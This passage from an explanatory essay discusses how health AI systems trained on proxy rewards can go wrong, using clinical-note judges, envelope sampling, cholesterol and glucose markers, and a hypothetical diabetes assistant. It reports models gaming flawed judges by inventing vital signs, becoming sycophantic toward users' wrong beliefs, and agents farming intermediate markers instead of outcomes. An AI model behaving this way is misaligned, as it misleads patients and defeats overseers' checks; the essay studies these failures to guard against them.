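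A developer can correct the judge by having experts label some notes and rewriting the judge's instructions based on those labels. But it is hard to choose notes that reveal the flaw. Before training, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so if experts label eight typical notes, there is about a 12% chance that at least one will have this fault.

Dandapanthula and colleagues instead chose notes that a model would likely write after training on the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on the less common ones. They call this envelope sampling. In each case they labeled eight notes, revised the judge and trained the writer on the new scores.

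| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Overall quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original completeness score rose in both trained versions, so a developer looking only at that score would have judged both successful. The difference between them showed up in the overall quality score, which was not part of the training reward. Eight well-chosen labels prevented most of the damage, but the resulting notes were barely better than the untrained model's.

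They found the same pattern when a model answered trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing the model for the judge's score raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while correcting it with 256 envelope samples reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

This is good evidence that developers should look for flaws where training is likely to lead, not in typical output. But the expert in the clinical experiment was another AI model, because doctors could not review thousands of notes. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which, according to the paper, usually cannot be verified. Experts can also label only the errors that are visible in the material they review. A cardiologist could not have told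 from a recording with the premature beats suppressed that encainide was dangerous.

### Several measures

A harm that one measure misses may show up in another. If three measures each miss a certain kind of harm 30% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it about 3% of the time. In practice, their failures are often related. Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL, and adding a third cholesterol measure would not have helped, but measuring blood pressure did, because it could reveal a different kind of effect. Neth points out more generally that even a large set of proxies can leave out something nobody can measure.

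It also matters how developers use the extra measures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that adding a marker to a reward that already includes the outcome can lead an agent to pursue the marker instead. In its central example, an agent gets a large reward for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. The flawed reward also gives the agent one-twentieth as much for every step it spends at an intermediate stage. If a full round trip takes more than about 20 steps, the agent gets more reward by staying at that stage forever.

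Health rewards can easily have this structure, because markers change every day and serious outcomes are rare. Suppose a designer gives 100 points for a year without a hospital stay and one point for each day of good glucose readings. A policy with perfect readings and a hospital stay every year earns 365 points a year, while a policy with good readings on half the days and no hospital stays earns about 283. The reward favors the first policy, even though the designer weighted a year without a hospital stay 100 times as heavily as a day of good readings. Extra markers are therefore safer as alarms that prompt someone to investigate than as additional ways to earn points.

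### Limits on departure from current practice

Developers can also penalize a system for acting very differently from doctors. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine can't do harm by improving the proxy if it leaves every feature the proxy omits unchanged. However, the designer would have to know those features or restrict the machine's changes to the world in general, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. In a glucose simulation, penalizing a policy for putting patients in unusual states worked well at some penalty strengths and poorly at others.

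A limit that keeps an AI system close to current medical practice also preserves that practice's mistakes. In 1988, a system that had to stay close to what cardiologists did would have kept recommending encainide and flecainide. The limit is more useful where outcome trials support ordinary care than where doctors are themselves relying on an untested marker.

People could also let the system depart from current practice but keep revising its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining if they regularly switch the proxy to whatever matters most at the moment. In the glucose example, once x is 4 and y is 2, the same resources add four times as much to y as to x, so the system should stop improving glucose control. Neth objects that this requires measuring all the features, including those that people left out because they could not measure them. He prefers the weaker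 rule of stopping when things are getting worse overall.

That rule works only if someone can detect the harm. Doctors could not see the extra deaths on encainide in their own practices, and in ACCORD the extra deaths took about two years to appear. Stopping early is a reasonable rule for harms that appear quickly and often, such as hypoglycemia, but for rare or delayed harms it needs a comparison group.

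### Asking the patient

Patients know some of what the measures leave out, such as whether they fear hypoglycemia more than eye disease. Asking them takes only a few minutes, though it has to be repeated because preferences change. But patients cannot tell whether a treatment is increasing their risk of a stroke.

Asking patients about their goals is also different from rewarding a system for pleasing them. Wang and Huang point out that people who rate answers may struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from an agreeable mistake. A system trained on their ratings will then become too agreeable. A patient's stated goals should help determine what the system aims for, but their satisfaction with each answer is just another proxy.

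### A consumer health assistant

Consumer health assistants raise all these problems together, because they advise patients with no doctor in between. A hypothetical assistant for people with type 2 diabetes might read a glucose sensor, answer questions about food, exercise and symptoms, and tell users when to call a doctor. The company might train it on users' ratings and an AI judge's scores, and advertise that users spend more time in their target glucose range.

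None of these measures would show whether the assistant keeps people out of the hospital. Suppose 10% of its users are admitted each year. A trial would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, and about 14,700 to detect a rise to 11%. That would be very large for a drug trial, but a company with a million users would need fewer than 3% of them to volunteer. It could give half the volunteers the assistant's advice and the other half only their sensor readings, then compare admissions. If the company later changed the reward, it could repeat the trial with the new version.

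Doctors should review the system's answers before its release, but a random sample may be of little use. If one answer in 1,000 tells a user with chest pain to wait until morning, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including such an answer. The company would do better to train a test version heavily on the ratings and the judge, then have doctors examine its answers about chest pain, confusion and very low glucose.

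The assistant should not change insulin doses without a doctor, and it should normally stay within the user's existing treatment plan. These limits would prevent many dangerous errors, but the assistant would also end up helping a frail 80-year-old pursue an HbA1c target that their doctor should have relaxed years ago. The assistant could reduce that risk by asking users once or twice a year about falls, hypoglycemia and what they most want from treatment, and by suggesting a review when the answers don't fit the target.

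Outsiders should be able to check most of this from a company's documents, which should state the measures used in training, the outcomes kept out of training, how many people were followed and for how long, and what result would make the company withdraw a version. If the documents report only user ratings, benchmark scores and glucose time in range, they offer the same kind of evidence that doctors had for encainide in 1988, when the drug was known to suppress irregular heartbeats but had not been shown to prevent deaths.
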